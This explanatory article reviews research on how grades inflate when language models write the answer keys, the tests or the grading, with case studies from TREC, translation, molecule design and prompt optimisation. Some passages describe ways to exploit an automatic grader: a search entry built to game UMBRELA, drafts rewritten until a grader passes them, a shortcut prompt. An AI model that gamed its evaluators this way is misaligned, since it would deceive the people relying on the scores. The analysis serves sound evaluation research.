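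These results are compatible with Yuan and colleagues' finding that wrong labels cause most self-bias, which is a model's advantage over other models. Having a different model write the labels can remove much of that advantage, but mistakes that most models make remain in the labels and raise all the models' scores. If the engineer had another company's model relabel the tickets, the comparison between prompts written by different models might be fairer, but those prompts could all keep an advantage over the staff's classifier.

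Kim and colleagues took the most accurate model from each company on Helm and used its answers as the key for marking the other models. Models less accurate than the one that supplied the key generally scored too high, especially if they came from the same company. More accurate models scored too low, because a model gets no credit for being right where the key is wrong. A team that used such a key to look for something better than the model that wrote it would tend to underrate the best candidates.

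### Answers that several models agree on

Some teams try to improve an answer key by asking one model the same question many times, or by asking several models, and recording the most common answer. Such agreement is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which GPT-4.1 answered difficult science questions 50 times each. In 77% of cases, the model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time. The most common answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, so an answer key built only from consistent answers would have been wrong almost half the time. GPT-4.1 is an older model and got only about half of these questions right, so consistency may be a better sign of correctness in stronger models. In an exploratory check, Ding also found that the smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance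 would explain.

Asking more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% the vote was wrong even though some model had the right answer.

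*Hidden Clones* (2026) estimated how many independent opinions a group of models contains by comparing which questions 17 models that process both images and text got right. The average correlation was 0.67 between models of the same family and 0.53 between models of different families. By one statistical measure, the 17 models were worth fewer than three independent voters. Part of this correlation arises because some questions are harder for every model, but an answer key is also most likely to be wrong on those questions.

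## Graders that come from the same model as the candidates

Suppose the company now wants a language model to draft replies to its tickets as well as sort them. Replies have no fixed answer key, so the engineer has the same model grade each draft as good or bad. The grader's mistakes can raise scores just as wrong answer keys do. A grader also creates a new problem, because a candidate can use it to choose its answers.

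### A grader can do the candidate's job

Suppose 60% of the model's drafts are good, and the grader passes 90% of good drafts and 30% of bad ones. A candidate that writes one draft per ticket scores 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 30 = 66%, which is 6 points above the true rate. Another candidate shows each draft to the grader and rewrites it until one passes, so it scores 100%, but only 54/66, or 82%, of its replies are good. Its replies are 22 points better than the first candidate's, but its score is 34 points higher, so inflation grows from 6 points to 18.

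The calculation assumes that the grader's mistakes on different drafts are unrelated. If the grader had the refund policy wrong, it might reject every correct reply to a refund request, and the candidate would keep rewriting until it produced an incorrect one.

Researchers who evaluate search engines have studied this problem closely because their graders and candidates do almost the same job. The grader decides whether a document is relevant to a query, and the candidate, a search engine, ranks documents by likely relevance. Soboroff (2024) argues in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* that both are predictions of relevance, so one could equally treat the search engine's output as the truth and score the grader against it. If a model were the best available judge of relevance, developers would use it as the search engine.

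Soboroff also proves that no system can score higher than a ranking copied from the answer key. If a model wrote the key, scores therefore can't reflect any ability beyond that model's own, which is why such keys underrated the most accurate models in the study by Kim and colleagues. Human labels also limit what scores can reflect, but the limit is the ability of the people the search engine is meant to serve.

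In 2001, Soboroff and two co-authors labelled randomly chosen documents from search systems' pooled results as relevant. The resulting answer key mainly rewarded systems for returning the same documents as the others. The best systems then looked as bad as the worst, because both returned documents that the others did not.

One reply is that a good grader may be too slow and expensive to run on every search. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) raises the circularity problem and expects rankers to be much smaller models than graders. But the paper also suggests that developers might make these smaller models by distillation, training them to imitate a larger model. If the larger model is also the grader, the ranker will learn some of its mistakes.

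*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight rerankers, which are models that reorder search results, as graders. It compared them with UMBRELA, which prompts GPT-4o to rate how well a passage answers a query. The rerankers matched human judgements at least as well as UMBRELA did in about 40–50% of comparisons. They also tended to give the highest scores to themselves and to other models in their family. For example, the 7-billion-parameter version of RankLLaMA ranked itself first and the 13-billion version second, while the 13-billion version reversed that order.

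Soboroff allows an exception for a grader that has information the candidates lack, such as human relevance labels for the test queries. A grader of support replies might have the customer's refund record. It could then catch mistakes that the same model would make without the record.

### Search systems that reorder their results with the grader

*LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) contains the clearest measurements of circular grading. It responds to a claim that UMBRELA could replace human assessors at TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems run by the US standards agency NIST. In 2024, UMBRELA's ranking of 75 systems agreed closely with the human ranking (Kendall's tau of 0.89).

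Clarke and Dietz simulated what would happen if every system used UMBRELA as its last step. They took each system's results, moved the passages that UMBRELA had rated highest to the top, and scored the new rankings twice, once with UMBRELA's ratings and once with human ones. The score was NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant passages come first.

Twelve of the reordered systems scored above 0.95 by UMBRELA's ratings. By human ratings, the same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72, so the automatic score was too high by at least 0.23. Agreement about which systems were better also fell:

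| Systems compared | Tau, original results | Tau, after reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the top five reordered systems, tau was −0.40. Five systems make ten pairs, so if there were no ties, UMBRELA and the human assessors ordered seven of them differently.

The inflated scores are stronger evidence than the negative tau. The human assessors had judged only 27 queries, and their ratings put the top twelve systems within 0.04 of one another, so chance could easily have changed the order. Agreement among the top 15 and top 20 was also weak before any reordering. The simulation is also an extreme case, because the systems used the same ratings that later scored them.

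The reordering also improved the systems, since human-judged scores rose consistently when Clarke and Dietz applied UMBRELA's ratings, as they did for the support replies in the calculation above. Adding the grader as a component would therefore be a sensible improvement, and a developer who did so could make it useless as a measure without intending to cheat.

Two systems that Clarke's team entered in the competition differed greatly in how closely their automatic and human rankings agreed. For one, the team reordered the organisers' baseline results using a language model's relevance ratings. This moved the baseline from 7th to 3rd place by automatic grading and from 9th to 4th by human grading, so most of the improvement was real. The team designed the other to exploit the automatic grader. It pooled the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade them, and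 then had a model compare the best ones in pairs. This entry came 5th by automatic grading and 28th by human grading. The team did not need UMBRELA's exact prompt to exploit the grader.

### Models that write and grade their own translation tests

In the search experiments, people or other systems supplied the queries. When one model both writes and grades a test, both roles may bias the scores in its favour. Xu and colleagues measured the two effects in machine translation, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.

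The main experiment covered translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, languages for which models have relatively little training text. For each language, each model wrote 200 source texts. All three models translated them, and the model that had written the texts graded the translations from 1 to 6. Xu and colleagues converted the grades to ranks, with 1 as the best, and defined

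self-bias = a model's rank on its own test − its average rank on the other models' tests

A negative number means a model ranks itself better than the others rank it. The table gives ranks averaged over the four languages. The ranks can average less than 2 because translations with equal grades share a rank.

| Translations by | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test | Self-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
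| Gemini | **1.222** | 1.509 | 1.457 | −0.261 |
| GPT | 1.525 | **1.222** | 1.506 | −0.294 |
| Claude | 1.564 | 1.782 | **1.123** | −0.550 |

For Claude, the calculation is 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782)/2 = −0.550. Claude came last on both of the other models' tests and first on its own, so a team choosing a translation model would get a different answer depending on which model made the test.

To isolate the effect of writing the test, Xu and colleagues kept the generated texts but replaced the grader with MetricX-QE, an automatic translation metric. Google developed both MetricX-QE and Gemini, but the metric is separate from all three models. They also measured the effect of grading alone by having the models grade translations of human-written texts.

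| What the model did | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the test | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Wrote and graded the test | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |
| Graded a human-written test | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |

Self-bias was significantly larger for all three models when they both wrote the test and graded the answers. Writing the test alone produced about four fifths of GPT's combined self-bias, half of Gemini's and a sixth of Claude's. An independent grader would therefore have removed most of Claude's advantage but little of GPT's.

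The figures for grading alone come from different texts, so they can't be added to the figures for writing. GPT and Gemini even showed more self-bias when grading human-written tests than when they wrote the tests and graded them.

Self-bias is a limited measure because it treats the other models' rankings as a stand-in for the truth. If Claude's translations really were the best but the other two graders ranked them lower, Claude's accurate ranking of its own work would count as bias. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) makes the general point that a grader may score its own model's output higher because that output is better or clearer. This objection applies less to the figures for writing alone, because the same outside metric scored every test and only the source texts changed.

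### Why a model does better on texts it wrote

Part of the advantage may come from avoiding difficult material. In the main experiment, each model wrote a reference translation along with each source text. When Xu and colleagues asked for the source texts alone, the resulting translations were worse, which suggests that the models had been writing texts they could translate. The difference was large for Gemini, whose error score on Bemba rose from 2.73 to 8.49, but small for Claude, whose score rose from 3.89 to 4.07.

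Avoidance cannot be the whole explanation, because self-bias persisted without the reference translations. On Bemba, it shrank slightly for Gemini, from −0.591 to −0.515, but grew for GPT, from −0.202 to −0.253, and for Claude, from −0.617 to −0.763.

Xu and colleagues also found that each model's texts resembled one another, even though the prompts specified a range of topics, lengths and styles. They compared texts with chrF, which measures overlap in short runs of characters on a scale from 0 to 100, and averaged each text's scores against its five closest matches. GPT's Bemba texts scored 37.8 against GPT's other texts but only about 32 against Gemini's and Claude's.

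Some of the similarity came from texts that had broken down into repetition. In 22.3% of Gemini's texts and 5.8% of GPT's, a four-word sequence appeared at least ten times. Gemini was somewhat better than the other models at translating its own broken texts into normal English. But none of Claude's texts had this fault, and Claude had the largest combined self-bias.

If repetitive texts cause self-bias, more varied ones should reduce it. Xu and colleagues tested this on Aymara and Bemba by selecting the 50 most similar and the 50 most varied of each model's 200 texts.

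| Test and scorer | Texts | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes, MetricX-QE scores | Most similar | −0.240 | −0.296 | −0.205 |
| | Most varied | −0.170 | −0.195 | +0.045 |
| Model writes and grades | Most similar | −0.400 | −0.280 | −0.685 |
| | Most varied | −0.250 | −0.265 | −0.600 |

Varied texts significantly reduced self-bias for every model when MetricX-QE did the scoring. When the models also graded, the reduction was smaller for GPT and Claude, and no longer significant for GPT. Filtering the texts therefore reduces one source of bias but leaves most of the bias that comes from the grader.

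Self-bias was much smaller, within 0.15 of zero, when the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara. Some models ranked themselves slightly worse than the other models ranked them. Xu and colleagues attribute the smaller bias to the models' greater fluency in English, which leaves fewer recognisable habits in the texts. They report a similar pattern for chatbot prompts, where self-bias was near zero in English and Korean and larger in Bemba and Aymara. GPT was an exception, with a self-bias of about −0.2 in English, Korean and Bemba.

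Comparisons between clearly unequal models were more reliable. When the same three models wrote and graded Bemba tests for three weaker, openly available models, all three graders ranked the weaker models in the same order. An English-speaking company could therefore expect less distortion than these translation results suggest, particularly if its candidates differ widely in quality.

### Does sharing a model with the grader help a search system?

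Clarke and Dietz gave systems direct access to the grader's ratings. Most real systems only use the same model as the grader or a similar one, and the evidence on how much that raises their scores is mixed.

Rahmani, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *SynDL* that GPT-based systems did not rank higher under GPT-4's labels than under human labels. They used GPT-4 to label 637,063 pairs of queries and passages from five years of TREC competitions. For the 37 systems entered in 2019, the resulting ranking had a tau of 0.86 with the human one. To check for bias, they sorted the 2023 systems by whether these used GPT models, T5 models, both or neither, and compared the results by eye on a scatter plot, which could hide a small effect.

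In 2025, Rahmani and colleagues, including three other members of the earlier team, used a statistical model to look for bias in the 2023 entries. The analysis covered 35 systems and 82 queries, with results scored once using human labels and once using GPT-4's. It adjusted for features such as query length and difficulty.

| Estimated effect of GPT-4's labels | MAP | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| Increase for traditional systems | +0.069 | +0.207 |
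| Extra increase for GPT-based systems | +0.032 | +0.018 (not significant) |
| Extra change for systems combining T5 and GPT | −0.027 | +0.003 (not significant) |

MAP is another measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1. GPT-4's labels raised scores substantially even for systems that used neither GPT nor T5. The extra benefit for GPT-based systems was small and appeared on only one measure. Systems that combined GPT with T5 lost a little on that measure.

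The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. An extra 0.02 or 0.03 can raise a system's score without changing its rank, so the earlier scatter plot could look unbiased even if the later estimate is right. The main effect is that GPT-4 grades leniently, which inflates every system's score but mostly preserves their order.

Other graders are lenient too. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on TREC passages that people had labelled. When the models had to choose between relevant and not relevant, they overrated 19–45% of passages and underrated 2–11%. They were more than 95% confident on average even when they were wrong, so a team could not find the mistakes by checking the least confident ratings.

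*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) reports a much stronger bias towards language-model rankers. It compares these rankers with an ideal ranking made by sorting the same 100 search results by their human labels. The table shows some of the paper's NDCG results for the 2019 TREC queries.

| Ranking method | Human labels | Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 0.506 | 0.712 |
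| Reordered by FLAN-UL2, in pairs | 0.734 | 0.928 |
| Reordered by Gemini 1.5 Flash, in pairs | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Ideal order by human labels | 0.892 | 0.864 |

Under Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels, all seven language-model rankers beat the ideal ranking. Balog and colleagues interpret this reversal as a clear bias in favour of such rankers. However, the ideal ranking is copied from the human labels, which gives it an unusual advantage under them. It would probably lose points under any other set of labels, including a second person's.

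Keyword search is a fairer comparison. Its score rose by 0.21 when Gemini replaced the human assessors, and the scores of the seven language-model rankers rose by about 0.19 to 0.21. Gemini therefore graded more leniently overall but showed little extra favour towards language models over keyword search, although rankers that already score highly have less room to rise.

Balog and colleagues also tested whether the grader gave higher scores to passages written by a language model. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages and Gemini 1.5 Pro grade both versions. The ideal ranking's score changed from 0.883 to 0.868 on the 2019 queries and from 0.818 to 0.825 on the 2020 queries. Neither difference was significant, so at least in this test, the grader did not give higher scores to text in the style of its own model family.

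These studies suggest that score inflation depends on how closely a candidate reproduces the grader's decisions. Scores rose far above human judgements when candidates used the grader's own ratings, but the effect was small when candidates only contained a model from the same family. This is an inference from separate experiments, since no single study has compared these arrangements on the same systems.

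### Graders that favour similar models

Teams often exclude the grader from the list of candidates to avoid self-preference. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether this exclusion is enough. They had nine models grade 39 models' written answers to exam questions, without an answer key. The 39 models also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, which showed how accurate each one was and how similar its choices were to each grader's.

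Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers measured similarity as agreement beyond what accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For example, two unrelated models that each get 80% of four-option questions right would both be right 64% of the time and would choose the same wrong option about 1.3% of the time, so their expected agreement is about 65%. If two models with the same accuracy agree on 80% of questions, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

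All nine graders gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of the correlation reflected accuracy, since capable models resemble capable graders. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 and was significant for every grader.

As a grader, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Llama-3.1-70B did better, with 51% correct to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. A likely reason for the mismatch is that a grader without an answer key compares each answer with the one it would give, so it accepts mistakes it would also make. The study is observational, though, and similar models may share other features that a grader rewards.

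*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether a completely different type of grader makes different mistakes. It compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The decision models write no text and only give a probability for each permitted verdict. All five models graded essays, chatbot replies and other material that people had already graded.

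For each decision model, the researchers took its 12 most confident mistakes on each of seven sets of material and looked at the language models' 252 verdicts on those 84 items. The expected figures in the table are based on how often the language models gave the same wrong verdicts on comparable items.

| Decision model | Language-model verdicts that repeated its mistake | Expected if errors were independent |
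|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Decider | 86.5% | 47.9% |

Using each company's more expensive model changed the results only modestly, to 94.8% for Jev and 79.8% for the Decider. Combining graders did not help much either. When Rao and Callison-Burch simulated sending a decision model's uncertain cases to one of the three language models, accuracy never exceeded the best single grader's by more than 2.7 points.

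Some of these shared mistakes may be problems with the human labels. On material graded by several people, the graders disagreed with one another on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. The human graders may also have followed conventions missing from the models' written instructions. Switching to another model would not correct that omission, just as it would not correct the missing requirements in generated tests.

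## How picking the best of many candidates widens the gap

The company uses the highest-scoring of the engineer's 100 prompts. A prompt can score highly because it is good, because the particular tickets happened to suit it, or because it shares the generator's habits. Picking the highest score favours all three, so the winner's score is usually more inflated than the average prompt's.

### Luck with the particular tickets

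Suppose all 100 prompts would score 85% on an endless supply of generated tickets. On 1,000 tickets, each score has a standard deviation of √(0.85 × 0.15/1,000), or 1.13 points. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will score about 87.8%, or 2.8 points too high.

The true figure is probably lower, because all the prompts sort the same tickets and an easy batch raises every score. If the correlation between the prompts' sampling errors is 0.5, luck adds only about 2.0 points to the winner's score.

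Pintelas and Livieris derive an upper limit that doesn't require independent errors. If *s* is the standard deviation of one score and a team looks at *M* scores in all, the expected luck of the best one is at most

s × √(2 ln M)

For the engineer, the limit is 1.13 × 3.03, or 3.4 points. *M* counts every score computed on the validation set, so if the engineer revised each prompt ten times and scored every version, *M* would be 1,000 and the limit would be 4.2 points.

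The amount that luck adds to the winner's score grows slowly with the number of candidates and shrinks quickly with the number of tickets. With 1,000 equally good prompts instead of 100, the winner would score 3.7 points too high. With 100 prompts and 10,000 tickets, it would score only 0.9 points too high.

Rescoring the winner on a fresh batch of generated tickets also removes this luck, but not the rest of the inflation.

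### How much of the winner's lead is real

Prompts usually differ in both real competence and inflation. Write a prompt's score as *S = R + B*, where *R* is its real competence and *B* is its inflation, and leave luck aside for the moment. Suppose that *R* and *B* are independent across the pool and that each follows a normal distribution. If a prompt scores *d* points above the pool's average, its real competence is above average by an expected

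d × var(R) / (var(R) + var(B))

The fraction is the slope of the line that best predicts *R* from *S*, which is cov(R, S)/var(S). Because *R* and *B* are independent, this equals var(R)/(var(R) + var(B)).

The table applies this to two pools of 100 prompts. In the uniform pool, the prompts are almost equally good, as they might be if one model wrote them all from the same request.

| | Varied pool | Uniform pool |
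|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of real competence | 4 points | 1 point |
| Standard deviation of inflation | 3 points | 3 points |
| Standard deviation of scores | 5 points | 3.2 points |
| **Winner's lead over the average prompt** | **12.5 points** | **7.9 points** |
| Real part of the lead | 8.0 points | 0.8 points |
| Inflated part of the lead | 4.5 points | 7.1 points |
| Real lead of the truly best prompt | 10.0 points | 2.5 points |

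The winner is well ahead on the validation set in both pools, but in the uniform pool nine tenths of its lead is inflation. These figures exclude any inflation that all the prompts share, because it raises the average score without changing the lead.

Choosing by score still helps in both pools, since the winner is better than the average prompt. But adding prompts to the uniform pool helps very little. With 1,000 prompts, the winner's real lead would rise from 0.8 to 1.0 points, while the inflated part would rise from 7.1 to 9.2.

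Luck matters less here than when all the prompts were equal, because other factors now contribute to the winner's lead. With 1,000 tickets, luck accounts for about 0.6 points of that lead in the varied pool and 1.0 in the uniform one. An engineer who rescored the winner on fresh tickets would see its score drop by about the amount due to luck and might conclude that the rest of the lead was real.

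### When the assumptions fail

Real competence and inflation may not be independent. Better candidates can have less inflation, as the support staff's classifier did, because they lose credit when they are right and the key is wrong. If the correlation between *R* and *B* in the uniform pool were −0.5, the winner would lead by 6.6 points on the validation set but actually be about half a point worse than the average prompt.

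Inflation may also be far from normally distributed. Suppose one prompt identifies billing tickets by their invoice numbers, which adds 20 points to its score on generated tickets and nothing on real ones. If the other prompts have no inflation and real competence has a standard deviation of 4 points, the best of them will score about 10 points above their average. The prompt with the shortcut will almost always win, although its real competence is on average no better than the pool's.

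The calculation also assumes that the pool is fixed before scoring. Many systems instead use the scores to produce new candidates, as *SIPDO* does when it rewrites prompts after failures. The average inflation of the pool can then rise from round to round, because each round starts from candidates that an inflated score has already favoured. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* (2026), a review, describes the limitations of a scoring function as serious but relatively contained when chemists use it only to rank finished molecules, and more dangerous when the same score guides the search.

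### Control scores in molecule design

Drug researchers have tested this kind of search with control scores. A control score comes from a second, independently built scorer that the team never uses for selection. If the search is finding better candidates, the control score should rise along with the score that guides the search.

Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, applied this to programs that design molecules to act on a particular protein. Testing each molecule in a laboratory would be slow, so such programs usually rely on a classifier that predicts activity from a molecule's structure. The researchers used public data on three proteins, EGFR, JAK2 and DRD2. For each protein they split the known molecules into two halves with the same share of active ones and trained three classifiers:

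| Classifier | Training data | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | First half | Guides the search |
| Model control | First half, with a different random seed | Tracked only |
| Data control | Second half | Tracked only |

All three were random forests, which combine many decision trees. A molecule's score is the share of trees that vote "active", so it runs from 0 to 1. The model control can reveal molecules whose scores are inflated by quirks of one forest. The data control can also reveal molecules whose scores are inflated by chance patterns in the first half of the data.

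The researchers then used three search methods to maximise the optimisation score, running each one ten times per protein. The first mutated and recombined molecules, the second fine-tuned a neural network on the best molecules it had generated so far, and the third moved a swarm of points through a numerical map of possible molecules.

The optimisation score kept rising while the control scores lagged and sometimes fell. According to a summary of the paper, *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, the data control lagged further than the model control, so the choice of training data mattered more than the random seed. Renz and colleagues concluded that the searches were exploiting biases in the classifier that guided them. They advised stopping a search when the control scores stop rising.

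Following this advice leaves fewer known molecules for the classifier that guides the search, because some must be set aside for the data control. The EGFR data contained only 842 molecules, 40 of them active, so each half had about 20 active molecules.

### Did the search cause the gap?

Renz and colleagues' interpretation assumes that the three classifiers would give similar scores to ordinary high-scoring molecules. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, checked this assumption and found it was false.

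They set aside 10% of the original molecules and trained the three classifiers on the rest. To get smoother estimates, they enlarged the held-out set tenfold with close chemical variants. They didn't need to know whether these variants were active, because they only compared the classifiers' scores with one another.

The optimisation and data control scores already differed on the held-out molecules, and the difference grew with the optimisation score. Among the highest-scoring molecules, the difference was about 0.3 for all three proteins. For EGFR, even molecules with optimisation scores of 0.5–0.6 had data control scores below 0.2. A search that exploited nothing and only found more molecules like these would still produce the gap that Renz and colleagues saw.

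The formula for the winner's lead predicts this pattern. Each classifier's score reflects information supported by both halves of the data, plus errors of its own. Choosing molecules by one classifier's score also selects for that classifier's errors, and the other classifier doesn't share all of them. The classifiers' similar overall accuracy didn't reveal this because it depends on all the molecules, while selection uses only the top few.

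Langevin and colleagues turned this comparison into a test of whether a search makes the gap worse:

1. Divide the range of optimisation scores into 25 equal bins, and record the control scores of the held-out molecules in each bin.
2. At each step of the search, take the optimisation score of every new molecule and draw ten control scores at random from the matching bin.
3. Pool the draws and find the interval that contains 95% of them. This tolerance interval shows which control scores to expect if the search adds no exploitation of its own.
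4. Compare the new molecules' actual control scores with the interval. Scores below it would mean that the original disagreement can't explain the gap.

The control scores never fell below the interval. Langevin and colleagues accept that this doesn't rule out exploitation. The test is lenient because it compares average control scores with an interval for individual molecules, and averages vary much less. An average could be well below its expected value and still be inside the interval. The test also can't assess optimisation scores higher than any in the held-out set, because there is nothing to compare them with.

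They applied similar reasoning to Renz and colleagues' finding that the generated molecules resembled the first half of the data more than the second, which had looked like a sign of exploitation. For EGFR and DRD2, the top-scoring 5% of held-out molecules also resembled the first half more, although no search had produced them.

Langevin and colleagues then repeated the searches in two settings where the classifiers already gave similar scores. For JAK2, they used 200 trees instead of 100 and required at least three molecules in each final branch, so that the forests relied less on single examples. For a fourth protein, ALDH1, they paired similar molecules and split each pair between the two halves. The large gap between the optimisation and control scores disappeared in both settings.

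This is good evidence that much of the original gap came from the classifiers. It is weaker evidence that the searches did no harm, because the researchers also started the searches from the held-out molecules instead of a random sample from a large database. That change alone might have kept the searches closer to familiar chemistry. Pairing similar molecules also made the data control less independent, since two classifiers trained on near-copies of the same data tend to make the same mistakes.

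Some of the molecules were still poor even when all the scores agreed. One search produced structures with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds, which Langevin and colleagues described as highly unlike drugs. A falling control score is therefore a useful warning, but a rising one may mean only that the classifiers miss the same flaws. Neither team made the molecules and tested them in a laboratory, so nobody knows how good they really are.

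The two teams' disagreement matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If the search is the problem, the remedy is to stop it earlier. If the classifiers are the problem, the remedy is to collect more data or build more stable ones. Under either explanation, the score that guided the search was too high for the molecules it selected.

### Gains from rewriting prompts

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) measured how much of a validation gain carries over to test items when a language model improves prompts. GPT-5 rewrote the prompts for at most three rounds per run, and two smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini, used them on five existing benchmarks. GPT-5 never saw the test items or their results.

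Of the 19 runs, 17 ended with a changed prompt. In those 17, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation items and 5.2 points on the test items, so about two thirds of the gain carried over. Validation accuracy rose in 12 runs, and in three of those, test accuracy fell by one item.

Results varied widely around the average. Ten of the 17 runs used subjects from MMLU, a general knowledge test, where the gains were small and nearly equal, at 2.9 and 2.6 points. The table shows the other seven.

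| Benchmark | Model using the prompt | Validation gain | Test gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay (law) | GPT-4o-mini | +12.0 | −2.0 |
| Hearsay (law) | GPT-4.1 Mini | +20.0 | +2.0 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | GPT-4o-mini | +15.8 | +4.8 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | GPT-4.1 Mini | +14.3 | +23.8 |
| AIME (mathematics) | GPT-4.1 Mini | +6.2 | −3.3 |
| PUPA (privacy) | GPT-4o-mini | +13.3 | +10.5 |
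| PUPA (privacy) | GPT-4.1 Mini | +23.3 | +26.3 |

GPT-5 did not write these benchmarks, and the validation and test items generally came from the same source, so the lost third of the gain reflects luck and tuning to particular items, not a shared generator. Luck alone could account for the loss. With 25 validation items and 85% accuracy, the best of three equally good prompts would score about 6 points too high if the errors were independent. But eight of the 19 runs kept the last prompt instead of the best one, so luck from picking the best can't have affected them.

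From the second round on, GPT-5 also received the validation items as feedback, so it could tailor the prompts to them. A separate check suggests that such feedback can raise scores substantially. When Mitra and Mahmud showed GPT-5 the test items as feedback, accuracy on those items reached 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when they withheld them.

PUPA is the only benchmark here whose test is not cleanly separated from the candidates. It measures how well a model answers a request without revealing private details to an outside service, and GPT-5 judges the quality of the answers. GPT-5 also wrote the prompts, so it helped to grade its own work on both the validation and the test items. A prompt that got better only at satisfying GPT-5 would gain on both, so PUPA's validation gains could carry over well to the test without being real. Without the two PUPA runs, the table's averages fall to 13.7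 points on validation and 5.1 on test.

### Models evolved on generated tasks

*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) describes AC/DC, a system closer to the engineer's situation. It evolves language models and the tasks used to score them at the same time. It starts with three versions of one model, usually a general one and specialists in mathematics and code. In each of 50 generations, it produces eight new models by blending the weights of existing ones and adding random changes. It then keeps models that score well or solve tasks that better-scoring models fail.

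A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, writes the tasks and the code that marks the answers. It makes tasks harder or easier depending on how many of the current models solve them. Three of the four main experiments evolved Qwen models, so the candidates and the tasks came from closely related sources.

The system also discards tasks that no model can solve. This removes many broken tasks, but a task with a wrong answer key can stay in if one of the candidates makes the same mistake. Human reviewers judged 97.8% of a sample of tasks to be correct, but they were told to assess each task's definition and ignore its code implementation.

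In one of the paper's own examples, an evolved model received credit for an invalid proof of Bertrand's postulate, which states that there is always a prime number between *n* and 2*n*. The proof assumes, without justification, that a number far larger than 2*n* has only prime factors below 2*n*. Dai and colleagues still present it as a case where the evolved model succeeded and all three original models failed.

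The table compares the gains on generated tasks with those on eight human-made benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. The benchmark columns compare three evolved models with the three originals. "Any of three" counts a question as solved if at least one of the three models answers it correctly, and "one chosen answer" uses a single answer picked automatically from the three.

| Model family | Generated tasks: best original | Generated tasks: best evolved | Benchmarks: any of three | Benchmarks: one chosen answer |
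|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 50.6% | 61.3% | +2.1 points | −1.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 | 56.2% | 63.5% | +4.4 points | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3 | 56.6% | 62.6% | −0.2 points | −0.5 points |
| DeepSeek | 44.2% | 41.8% | +9.7 points | +11.7 points |

The Qwen models gained 6 to 11 points on the generated tasks but showed small or mixed results on the benchmarks. The difference doesn't measure inflation, because the generated-task scores are for single models and the benchmark results are for groups of three. But a company that looked only at the generated tasks would have expected a much clearer improvement.

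The DeepSeek models show the opposite pattern. The best evolved model scored slightly below the best original on the generated tasks, yet the group improved the most on the benchmarks. DeepSeek was the only family in the table unrelated to the task writer, which would fit the idea that Qwen models benefited from Qwen's tasks. But four families are too few to establish this, and the DeepSeek specialists had more room to improve because they were weak outside their own subjects. In a fifth experiment, with Llama 3 models, the evolved models did worse than the originals on the benchmarks.

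Some of the benchmark gains may also reflect how the models were selected. AC/DC limited answers to 512 tokens (words or parts of words) during selection, which favoured concise models. When Dai and colleagues also limited answer length on the mathematics and code benchmarks, three evolved models gained a further 4.3 points on average over a single much larger model by the "any of three" measure. Whether this extra gain counts as real competence depends on whether users want short answers.

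Dai and colleagues also tested whether the generated tasks helped in choosing among the evolved models. They selected groups of three and eight models by different methods and measured the share of benchmark questions that at least one model in the group answered correctly, averaged over the four families.

| How they picked the models | Three models | Eight models |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 57.4% | 65.7% |
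| Highest individual scores on generated tasks | 59.9% | 67.4% |
| Most generated tasks solved by the group | 60.5% | 68.2% |

Picking groups by their scores on the generated tasks beat picking at random by about 2 to 3 points, so those scores did contain information about performance elsewhere. The paper doesn't report the chosen groups' lead on the generated tasks themselves, so a team can't work out what share of that lead was real.

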